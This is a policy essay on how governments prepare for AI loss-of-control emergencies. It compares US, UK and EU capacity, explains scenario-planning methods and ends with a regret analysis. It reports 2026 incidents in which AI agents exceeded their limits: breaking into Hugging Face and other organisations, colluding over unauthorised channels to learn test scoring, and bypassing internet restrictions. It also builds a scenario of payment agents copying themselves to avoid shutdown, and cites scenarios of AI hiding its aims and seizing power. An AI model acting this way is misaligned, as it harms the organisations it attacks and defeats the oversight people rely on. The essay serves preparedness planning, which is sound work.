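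This would improve scanning, but the legal basis is weak. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the charter only proposes to examine whether the law should require companies to report at all. Participants at the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account.

The charter gives the task force 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The report had not appeared by early December 2026. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last of these is the closest subject to loss of control in either report's remit.

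Two House Democrats objected to the arrangement. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. The closure of the Strategic Futures Group supports Trahan's point, since a later administration could close the task force just as easily.

Gottheimer's doubt is harder to settle. On 3 December the task force met companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI with Trump in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. These promises may make an escape less likely if the companies keep them, but they don't cover what the government would do after one.

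The administration had started to build technical capacity before the task force existed. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also gave the personnel office 60 days to widen recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed a separate memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence. In the group's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, its president praised the focus on technical talent and testing. So the United States has lost some of its general long-range foresight while gaining expertise in AI.

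### The United Kingdom

Britain is well ahead of most governments in technical expertise. It founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100m and exempted it from the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. The institute assembled a team of leading researchers within three months, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think-tank. The government has since pledged another £240m. The institute has tested leading American models, and one of its teams tracks warning signs and briefs senior decision-makers.

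Access to ministers became more direct in July 2026. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce, which took over responsibility for the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. But the government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, describes the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth. Officials with that remit may rarely use their access to the prime minister to discuss emergencies.

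The UK's Government Office for Science has also published five AI scenarios for testing policy, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026). Legal powers are the weakest part of anticipation capacity.

In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned. He argued that the government had no clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for developing their products safely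 and that the bill would improve the security of essential services and data centres.

The point about other countries is correct, but a power that reaches only some of the machines can still be useful. Blocking public access to a model is also different from switching off the computers running an escaped copy. A better objection would have been that officials might act on a false alarm and shut down a data centre that hospitals depend on. Parliament could limit that danger by requiring expert advice and a quick review by a judge. Officials did say that any further measures would have to be proportionate.

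The government shifted its position within weeks. On 12 October it announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. It also said it would look at how companies could report near misses and explore whether the bill and related rules should do more about loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

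Most of these measures are commitments to examine something. The most developed one extends two pilots in which AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems. This extension will help against cyberattacks whether or not an AI ever escapes. Still, the national risk guide published in July left loss of control off its list of the most significant dangers, and three months later the government was explicitly preparing for it.

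In the October announcement, ministers also made the unusual admission that an incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that coping with it would need "new expertise and capabilities". They were therefore conceding that the British government was not keeping up with AI, even though it was ahead of most other governments.

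The Institute for Government, a think-tank that studies how Whitehall works, published *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, in which Gill and Shepley (2023) urged ministers to give domestic preparedness the same priority as international summits on AI risk. In December 2026 the institute published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, on what Burnham's government can do to deal with the risks.

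### The European Union

Negele and colleagues gave the EU a worse assessment than Britain. They concluded that Europe was not adequately prepared for AGI in its governments' awareness of AI progress, its economic position and bargaining power, or the quality of its existing strategies.

The European Commission's AI Office is the EU's main centre of AI expertise. It started with a budget of €46m, less than half the British institute's, although it serves a much larger population and also has to enforce the law. Its pay scales and hiring process slow its recruitment of technical staff. France has combined several bodies into a national institute for AI evaluation and security, which critics consider less flexible and less securely funded than the British one. Germany has AI units in many ministries but no equivalent institute.

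The comparison is limited because budgets measure only what a government puts in, and because the study's research ended in November 2025, before Britain broke up the department that housed its institute. The EU is also ahead of Britain in its legal powers. Its AI Office can regulate the companies that build the most advanced models and require information from them, and the AI Act lets the Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers would not stop copies already running without permission, but the information could help officials identify them.

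The AI Office has no mandate for defence or national security, which remain with member states. This would be a problem if a program were spreading and nobody knew whether it was an escaped AI or a hostile state's weapon. The Office could question the developer, but member states would hold the intelligence about the hostile state. Someone would have to combine the two quickly, and EU governments sometimes act slowly. Hungary once delayed an €18bn aid package for Ukraine that needed unanimous approval. AI regulation doesn't require unanimity, but tax and some budget decisions do.

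The EU's current budget shows how governments can fall behind the pace of AI. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated this budget, which runs until the end of 2027, officials expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026. A seven-year budget leaves little room to respond to such a change in forecast, though the new date may prove as wrong as the old one.

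Negele and colleagues want the European Commission's president to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", written within six months by someone with both technical credibility and political standing. The EU already publishes an annual foresight report that looks 10 to 20 years ahead, but it rarely says who should do what by when. The new report would give each action an owner and a deadline. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but a year after it appeared, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11 per cent. Negele and colleagues argue that governments could waste hundreds of billions of euros by acting before they understand the problem. That is a good reason to study large investments first, but not to delay cheap preparations such as a contact list.

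The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* puts more weight on speed. It points out that the AI Act took more than three years to pass, and recommends technical experts throughout government, faster ways to revise policy, and foresight that combines scenarios with quantified projections, similar to Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal. Two of the paper's writers also worked on the AGI study, so the two should not count as independent findings that Europe is unprepared.

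Much of the AGI study concerns competitiveness, including Europe's share of AI investment and the price of its electricity. A richer European AI industry would bring more experts and bargaining power, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone authority to shut down an escaped model. A country with no AI companies could still prepare its hospitals for a week without electronic payments.

### Finland, Canada and Singapore

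Finland, Canada and Singapore have a reputation for taking the future seriously, and all three appear in case studies of foresight abroad commissioned by Britain's Government Office for Science. The three countries differ most in how foresight reaches decision-makers.

Finland's government submits a report on the future to parliament once each term, and a permanent Committee for the Future responds. A minister could still leave out an unwelcome subject, but members of parliament from every party would have a chance to notice. Canada's specialist unit inside the federal government, Policy Horizons Canada, has no such guaranteed audience. Singapore's defence ministry borrowed scenario planning from Shell in the 1980s, and the country now has a Centre for Strategic Futures in the prime minister's office. One party has governed Singapore since independence, so its planners have had little reason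 to worry that a new government would abolish their work as Gabbard abolished *Global Trends*.

The Sustainable Governance Indicators, expert ratings published by the Bertelsmann Foundation in Germany, include a measure of how well governments support foresight. They cover Finland and Canada but not Singapore, so they can't be used to rank the three. They also rate procedures, so experts could reasonably give a country high marks for its foresight reports even if nobody knows whether those reports would help in an AI emergency.

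Canada, Singapore and Finland do not appear to have published plans for responding to an AI catastrophe. In 2024 Canada's Policy Horizons included "artificial intelligence runs wild" in a list of 35 possible disruptions, but the description was mainly about society failing to keep up with AI's rapid spread. Canada and Singapore have AI safety institutes, which do research and testing. Finland built up national stockpiles of essentials such as fuel, grain and medicines for wars and other interruptions to trade, and these would also be valuable if a cyberattack stopped payments and deliveries.

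Finland probably has a better system than Britain for getting foresight work to politicians, while Britain has more people who can test an advanced AI model. Neither is clearly ahead in preparing for AI catastrophe. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that Western governments lag behind others. But the comparison includes only one non-Western country, and governments may keep their emergency plans secret.

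### Explanations for the gaps

Electoral incentives apply in every democracy, so they can't explain why Britain built a well-funded testing institute and Germany did not. These incentives may also be changing. In a YouGov poll reported in The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026), one in three people in Britain named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Ministers who announce AI defences may now win some credit before anything goes wrong.

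A lack of expertise explains more of the difference between Britain and continental Europe, but governments' own rules seem to cause the shortage. Britain hired quickly once it lifted its usual pay limits, and Negele and colleagues conclude that continental governments lack political will more than talent. Expertise hasn't been enough, however, since Britain had the institute for three years before it announced work on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

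Divided responsibility better explains that delay, since testing a model and running an emergency are jobs for different parts of government. The American division is more complicated. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the June 2026 order gave the National Security Council no role, while the accompanying memorandum had the national security adviser review a joint AI security strategy. Neither document gave the vice president a formal task, although he had questioned AI executives about security in April.

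The Super Intelligence Force could bring this work together, but new bodies keep appearing. In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, and made it the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This coordination is useful for prosecuting a fraudster, but it does not settle who would take charge if an AI were spreading across American servers with no human offender to arrest.

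Britain offers a rough test of whether centralising responsibility helps. Burnham brought AI policy into the centre of government in July, and the measures on AI agents followed in October. But the revelations that summer that AI agents had broken into other organisations may have persuaded ministers to act, whoever was responsible for AI policy.

Dependence on foreign developers limits European governments, and reorganisation can't fix this. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to LBC, that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations. By October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the American government, so the gap may have been brief. But the episode suggests that even Europe's best testers may need a foreign company's permission to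 test new models.

Most of the world's AI computing power is also outside Europe. Negele and colleagues put the EU's share at nearly 5 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for the United States. A US shutdown order would therefore reach far more computers than a European one. But dependence on other countries can't be the general explanation for incomplete preparations, because the United States has most of the leading developers and computers and its own preparations are still incomplete.

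Governments may also have judged, with good reason, that the danger didn't justify much spending. Narayanan and Kapoor offer arguments for this position. But when the British government refused the shutdown power, it said the power would not work and did not use those arguments. A month later, its AI minister warned that failures of autonomous AI could become far more serious. The Trump administration's stated worry, that regulation will stifle AI development, concerns the drawbacks of acting more than the size of the danger. Reasoned doubt could still explain why some finance ministries have not paid for preparations.

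Officials in London and Washington can fairly reply that they have done more about AI in three years than governments usually do about a danger that has not yet caused a disaster. Tony Blair's institute sees a different problem, which is that the institutions advising political leaders are "simply not equipped for what is coming". It also warns against focusing only on AI's dangers and wants governments to use AI to identify threats and simulate the effects of policies. That might improve scanning and scenario work, but it would also make governments more dependent on a few AI companies. A ministry that relied on a model for advice would need another way to work if that model had to be shut down.

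## How to build scenarios of catastrophe

A ministry that wants to prepare for losing an AI system it relies on first needs a believable account of how that could happen. Planners can produce one by combining uncertainties, working backwards from a failure, imagining a worse outcome to a real near miss, or writing a single story with dated events. With any one method, planners tend to miss some catastrophes that they would find with another.

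### Combining uncertainties

The best-documented British example is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which officials developed in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts and published in April 2025. They first chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries get on. For each one they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. This gives 32 possible combinations, far too many for busy officials to read.

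The planners cut the list with morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s for problems with many interacting parts. They compare outcomes two at a time and judge whether both could be true in the same world. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four possible pairings of ends, so there are 40 pairings to check. Suppose the experts decide that extremely capable AI could not also be cheap and open to everyone. That judgement removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can be set in eight ways. The method saves more work when the scales are finer. Six axes with five positions each give 15,625 combinations, but only 375 pairings to check.

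The checks left 13 combinations. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The planners wrote a narrative for each, with names such as "AI Disappoints" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge".

AI changed so much in the next three years that officials rewrote the scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) kept the method but separated the effect on jobs from the spread of AI, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. "Distribution" covers how many companies and countries develop the leading models and how easily others can use them. "Security" covers whether AI stays under control and how much harm malicious people do with it. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty.

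| World | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress stalls and AI disappoints investors. In Take-Off, the most dangerous world, AI outperforms experts at almost everything. An arms race has put the leading AI in charge of critical systems, and it hides its aim of resisting human control.

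The 2026 report gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It also assumes that the UK government does nothing in response to events, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. This suits a department testing a proposal but is less useful to an emergency planner, because much of a catastrophe consists of failed responses, and the scenarios include none by the UK government.

### What the filter removes

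Extreme combinations can drop out at several stages. First, the planners limited the ends of each axis to what they thought plausible by 2030. The pairwise checks then removed combinations that seemed implausible, as well as contradictory ones. Schelling's warning about confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable applies to experts too. Finally, people voting for the most diverse set of five scenarios are unlikely to choose several disasters.

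The revised set has no scenario that combines mid-level AI capability with low security. A Capability score of 3 means AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can finish work that would take an experienced human a month or longer. Both scenarios with that score have a Security score of 4 or 5. Low security appears only where AI is relatively weak or outperforms experts at nearly everything, so a reader could conclude that moderately capable AI is fairly safe. The gap may be new, because "AI Wild West", the older scenario closest to Open Frontier, scored 3 for Capability. The revision cut this to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown.

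The 2026 report doesn't rule out the missing combination. Its annex on how the uncertainties interact says that security measures typically lag behind capability, which if anything makes the combination more likely. The planners could fairly reply that five worlds can't cover everything. They say the real future will mix elements of several, and they recommend also testing plans against sudden shocks. The health department has already extended three of the worlds into more extreme conditions. Planners could also avoid the vote by sampling combinations from two-ended axes, as a 2026 pilot did.

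Open Frontier deserves some credit for including rogue AI systems that gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages, even with Capability at only 1. But the economy keeps growing and the state keeps working, so the disruption is serious but not catastrophic.

### Working backwards from failure

The Government Office for Science recommends backcasting, in which officials describe a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there. Planners can avoid the filter by starting from a catastrophe instead and working back in the same way.

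Banks build scenarios of catastrophe with reverse stress tests. They start with the bank's failure and look for events that could cause it. In an ordinary stress test, they start with a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and calculate the loss. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, recommended reverse stress tests in *Principles for Sound Stress Testing Practices and Supervision* (2009).

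Suppose a bank has £200bn of mortgages and would fail if it lost £10bn. If it loses 40 per cent of each bad loan, it fails when borrowers default on £25bn of loans, an eighth of the total. Its managers then have to ask what could make that many people stop paying at once. They might find that a large share of their borrowers work in the same industry, which a test based on house prices would not have revealed.

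British regulators made reverse stress tests compulsory for banks from the end of 2010. Their guidance defined failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business, which may come well before it runs out of money. Similarly, a state's ability to respond can fail while it still has plenty of soldiers, doctors and cash, because it can't tell what is happening or get help to the right place.

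A government might define failure as being unable to get food, fuel and medicine to a tenth of the population for a week. Planners would then list what would have to go wrong together to cause it. One possibility is a cyberattack that stops payments. Another is a fault in an AI system that most delivery companies use to plan their routes. Either would leave shops empty, but a planner who started with a list of known threats might miss the second.

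The technique has two weaknesses. Managers who don't want to change anything can pick a route to failure so remote that nobody feels obliged to act. And all managers can trace routes only through the parts of the system they understand, while few officials know which AI models their suppliers depend on.

A premortem is quicker and needs no model. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A leader tells the team that its plan has failed disastrously, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons. The leader then goes round the room, taking one reason from each person until the lists run out. In one session Klein describes, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. People rarely volunteer that kind of reason while a plan is popular, but a premortem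 explicitly asks them for it.

In the self-copying AI scenario, the leader might say, "It is March 2030. The copies have been running for nine days and our plan has not stopped them. Why?" An engineer might write that the emergency contact at the developer had changed jobs. A junior official might write that the minister kept waiting for certainty, a point that would be hard to raise in an ordinary meeting with the minister's adviser present.

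According to Klein, 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it. The research examined the explanations people produced but did not establish that those explanations were right. In a later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, participants assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than other kinds of critique did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment could not show whether a premortem produces a better plan.

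### Making a near miss worse

Near misses give planners a starting point that sceptics can't call science fiction. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, proposes searching for extreme events by taking a real incident and asking how it could have turned out worse. Psychologists call this kind of thought a downward counterfactual, and a thought about how things could have gone better an upward one. After an accident, people mostly think upward and ask how they could have prevented it. They often give little thought to a lucky escape.

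In December 1994, hijackers seized an Air France airliner in Algiers and apparently meant to crash it in Paris. French commandos stormed the plane on the ground in Marseille. A planner who changed one detail, by supposing that the hijackers could fly the plane themselves, would have had a scenario close to the attacks of September 2001. An American commission on aviation security that met less than two years after the Air France hijacking left suicide hijackings out of its report.

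The AI incidents of 2026 offer similar material. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations to download, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably done it between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

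Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One model had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work on its most capable models.

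A downward search changes these events one circumstance at a time. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to link it to its own agents, but with incomplete records it might have taken weeks. The agents had little reason to continue once they understood the scoring, but a different test might have rewarded them for staying in the systems they entered. Tampering with a few popular files on Hugging Face could have spread the harm to thousands of organisations that download them. If the Anthropic breaches had come to light in the same week, investigators might have mistaken the two unrelated accidents for a coordinated attack by a hostile state.

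Planners should stop when a change would require something that was impossible in July 2026. If each of the four changes had an independent 1-in-5 chance (an invented figure), the chance of all four would be 1 in 625, which is still 160 times the 1-in-100,000 floor in the British government's older risk guidance. The exercise also separates the safeguards that worked from good luck. As far as the published accounts show, the agents' limited purpose was luck.

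AI testers can run the same test hundreds of times, whereas people planning for hurricanes or hijackings can only imagine past events happening again. The UK's AI Security Institute gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated network and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. The figure for an earlier model was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). With the filters off, the test overstates what the public version would do, but it gives planners a frequency for at least one step of a scenario.

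A search that begins with past incidents tends to miss risks that have not yet caused one. British officials, for example, added volcanic ash to their list of risks only after eruptions in Iceland. The 2026 incidents provide a lot of evidence about agents that break out of tests, but almost none about an AI-assisted biological attack or a seizure of power.

### One dated storyline

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, tried a different approach in 2021 with *What 2026 looks like*, which told a single story of AI progress year by year. The Centre for Future Generations later drew on it for early clues about what to track in its own scenarios. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published a longer and much more widely read successor, *AI 2027*.

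In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has an AI that programs better than the best humans, and each generation of AI helps build the next. That autumn a leaked memo reveals that the newest system is probably working against its makers, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it because a Chinese competitor is close behind, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down and keeps control of the AI, but a few people end up with enormous power.

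The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again, repeating this until they had a story they found plausible. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They later wrote the more hopeful ending as a branch from the same story.

This method makes planners explain how each stage leads to the next. The British worlds mostly lack such explanations. Take-Off gives an AI control of critical systems by 2030, but says little about who handed over which system and when. Dates also let people check a story against events before it ends. The AI Futures Project checked its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, while most of the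 qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the programming milestone, which the story placed 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028.

The team graded its own predictions, and only those for the first few months, which were mostly about better products and larger data centres. Getting these roughly right doesn't show that a later AI would deceive its makers, let alone kill anyone, and those are the claims most critics dispute. The measured delay is still useful, because a government that had based its timetable on the story could now adjust it.

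The title of *AI 2027* caused some confusion. The team meant 2027 as a likely year for the most important events, but some members already expected them later when the scenario was published. A single story also covers only one possible course of events. A British official who prepared for *AI 2027* would be ready for decisions made by an American company and the White House, but might never consider what would happen if payments stopped in Leeds.

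### A catastrophe with moderately capable AI

Cutting Security from 4 to 2 in Transformation Economy would fill the gap in the British set. The planners have already judged the other five scores compatible with each other, and those stay the same. In the resulting scenario, two American companies supply almost all the leading AI. British firms have built it into payments and other essential services, and have laid off many of the staff who used to do the work. Countries cooperate little. The following story combines the technology of 2030 with today's ministries and laws.

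On a Monday in February, one of the two companies updates the agents that British banks use to check and settle payments. The agents learned to avoid interruptions because interrupted work scored badly during training, and the company's tests did not reveal this. When a bank restarts its systems that night, its agents set up copies of themselves on computers that the bank rents elsewhere. Other banks' agents do the same.

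By Tuesday the copies are settling some payments twice and undoing each other's corrections. Banks restore their records from backups, which works for a few hours until the outside copies change them again. On Wednesday the banks can no longer tell which balances are right, so they suspend card payments and transfers.

The National Cyber Security Centre suspects a hostile state because the first signs look like sabotage. The developer takes two days to establish that its own agents are responsible. Officials then ask hosting companies to switch off the machines. Most British companies agree, although no law requires them to. But many copies of the agents are running abroad, and two governments don't reply.

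All the copies still depend on the developer's central model. The developer can't cut them off separately because they use the banks' own accounts, but on Saturday it offers to switch off the model for every customer in Britain. Ministers then discover that the same model orders stock for supermarkets and plans shifts in hospitals. They spend three days finding out what else would stop. When they agree, the copies and the other services all shut down. The second American company doesn't have enough spare computing power to replace them all, and the US government asks it to serve American customers first. The banks have to reconcile millions of accounts with a small fraction of the staff they had five years earlier.

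Ordinary payments resume after three weeks. By then the government has rationed fuel and sent soldiers to deliver food. Several thousand people have died, mostly patients who missed treatment and frail people who could not get supplies. If 30 per cent of economic activity stopped for those three weeks, the loss would be about £50bn, five times the threshold Hilton gives for the top score on the government's older impact scale.

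Much of the harm in this scenario comes from depending on two suppliers and from having nobody left to do the work by hand, both of which were already part of the published world. The scenario involves no superintelligence or malicious attacker, and the agents resist being switched off only out of a habit they learned in training.

Companies act on how secure they think a system is, so they could let insecure AI run payments. In this story, everyone would have scored Security at 4 until that Monday. Take-Off relies on a similar mistake, since it combines Adoption at 4 with Security at 1. An expert checking the combination for consistency might still object, because the annex to the 2026 report links high adoption with high security, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the agents to have failed in less important jobs first. The objection points to the weakest part of the story, which is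 that no earlier restart at any bank exposed the problem. A planner should either explain why or move the trigger to a system that companies rarely restart.

### How far the published sets go

Two think-tanks have published scenario sets that explore catastrophe further than the British set does. One of them, the Centre for Future Generations, used morphological analysis with more factors than the British planners had. According to its methodology, the team began with 25 factors, kept nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Like the British planners, it chose not to assign likelihoods.

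*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) has five scenarios with two endings each. One ending is a "Hot War" that involves an invasion of Taiwan, and another is "Loss of Control", in which AI systems try to consolidate their power in the early 2030s. The team first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but outside experts thought the United States and China might stay rivals for years without fighting. The team kept the war and added the experts' view as a second ending, whereas a vote might well have dropped one of the two.

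The ending closest to the story about the banks is "Decentralised mayhem", which the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes in full. In it, AI does not reach general intelligence, but in December 2027 a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download. Hackers use it to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. American authorities shut down thousands of infected servers at a cost of billions of dollars, governments pass new laws, and by 2029 constant vigilance has become normal around the world. The damage is widespread, but governments eventually bring it under control, so most countries would count it as a severe incremental disruption.

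*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three patterns of competition (many leading developers, two, or one), which makes 30 combinations. They chose five and openly favoured extreme ones, because governments neglect them.

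In CIGI's "Hyperpower", one company or government controls a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and could use it to rule the world permanently. It is one of the few published scenarios about concentration of power. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that anyone could control such a system, but they included the scenario because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control. Shell's planners had a similar reason for presenting futures they barely believed in. In CIGI's "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the superintelligence, and the possible results include human extinction.

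The most extreme scenario isn't necessarily the most useful for emergency planning. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it is probably too late to stop a rogue superintelligence once it can outthink humanity, so their advice is mainly about prevention, through international agreements on what nobody may build. They also suggest a last resort for catching such a system early, which includes shutting down large parts of the internet and keeping paper and offline backups. Emergency planners would learn most from a detailed story about that early stage, when a fast response could still change the outcome. The British scenarios stop before this point. Take-Off ends in 2030 with a hostile AI in place, and covers the "devastating harms" only in a paragraph on the outlook to 2040.

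Both think-tanks also dropped most cases of moderately capable AI that nobody can control. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out cases where AI does not automate research and developers have no reliable way to align it with their goals, because it considered misalignment a smaller concern there. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose scenarios in which less advanced AI is controllable, since it seemed easier to control, although they mention accidents with unreliable agents. This was a reasonable judgement in early 2025. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far short of superintelligence, but they still did something their developer had not authorised and did not notice for days. If three teams using different methods leave out the same cases, a government that only collects published scenarios will miss them too.

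Biological attacks also get little attention. The British and CIGI scenario sets both mention the danger, but neither includes a scenario centred on such an attack. A department responsible for public health would have to write its own.

### The cost of detail

The story about the banks has at least ten steps, from the hidden flaw in training to the shortage of staff. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. The story therefore probably won't happen, even though each step sounds likely. For ten steps to have an even chance of all happening, each would need a probability of about 93 per cent. The real figure for this story is surely far below 11 per cent, since several of its steps are much less likely than 80 per cent.

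An official who has just read a gripping account may want to prepare for that exact sequence of events. Scoblic and Tetlock warned about this danger of vivid detail, and experiments support their warning.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss the danger because the story is unlikely. If one route has an 11 per cent chance, the chance of the outcome is higher, because other routes can lead to it too. A flood at a data centre, a criminal gang or a trade dispute with Washington could also leave the country without electronic payments and with nobody to process them by hand. If there were six such routes, each with a 2 per cent chance, and no two could happen together, the chance of the outcome would be 12 per cent.

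A practical remedy is to cross out every detail of the finished story that doesn't affect what the government would have to do. Planners can remove the month and the flaw in training, provided that something still makes the agents spread. Three conditions remain: officials can't isolate the faulty system, switching it off stops other essential services, and too few people can do the work by hand. If each were 80 per cent likely, all three together would be about 51 per cent likely. Planners can keep the longer version for briefing ministers, as long as they test their preparations against the shorter one.

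## From scenarios to preparations

Officials can agree on how to prepare for a catastrophe even if they disagree about how likely it is, because the same preparation may make sense under very different forecasts. Planners find such preparations by working out how each option would turn out in each scenario and comparing the results.

### Regret

Three of the British government's scenarios for 2030 are Slow Burn, in which AI progress stalls; Transformation Economy, in which businesses come to depend on AI from a few companies; and Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts and resists human control. Ministers could do nothing to prepare. They could name a lead body for AI emergencies and have it agree points of contact with developers, hosting companies and other governments. Or they could pay for a full containment capability, with technical staff, legal powers to order shutdowns, and backups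 for the services a shutdown would interrupt. The losses below are invented figures in billions of pounds and include the cost of preparation.

| Option | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Lead body | 1 | 12 | 140 |
| Full containment | 10 | 14 | 60 |

No option is best in every scenario. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same scenario. In Take-Off, doing nothing loses £200bn and the best option loses £60bn, so doing nothing has a regret of £140bn.

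| Option | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 140 | 140 |
| Lead body | 1 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Full containment | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Under the minimax regret rule, ministers choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is containment. Its largest regret is having spent £10bn on a capability nobody needed. A robust option does acceptably well across many scenarios, even if it is best in none, so containment is robust if ministers can accept the risk of wasting £10bn.

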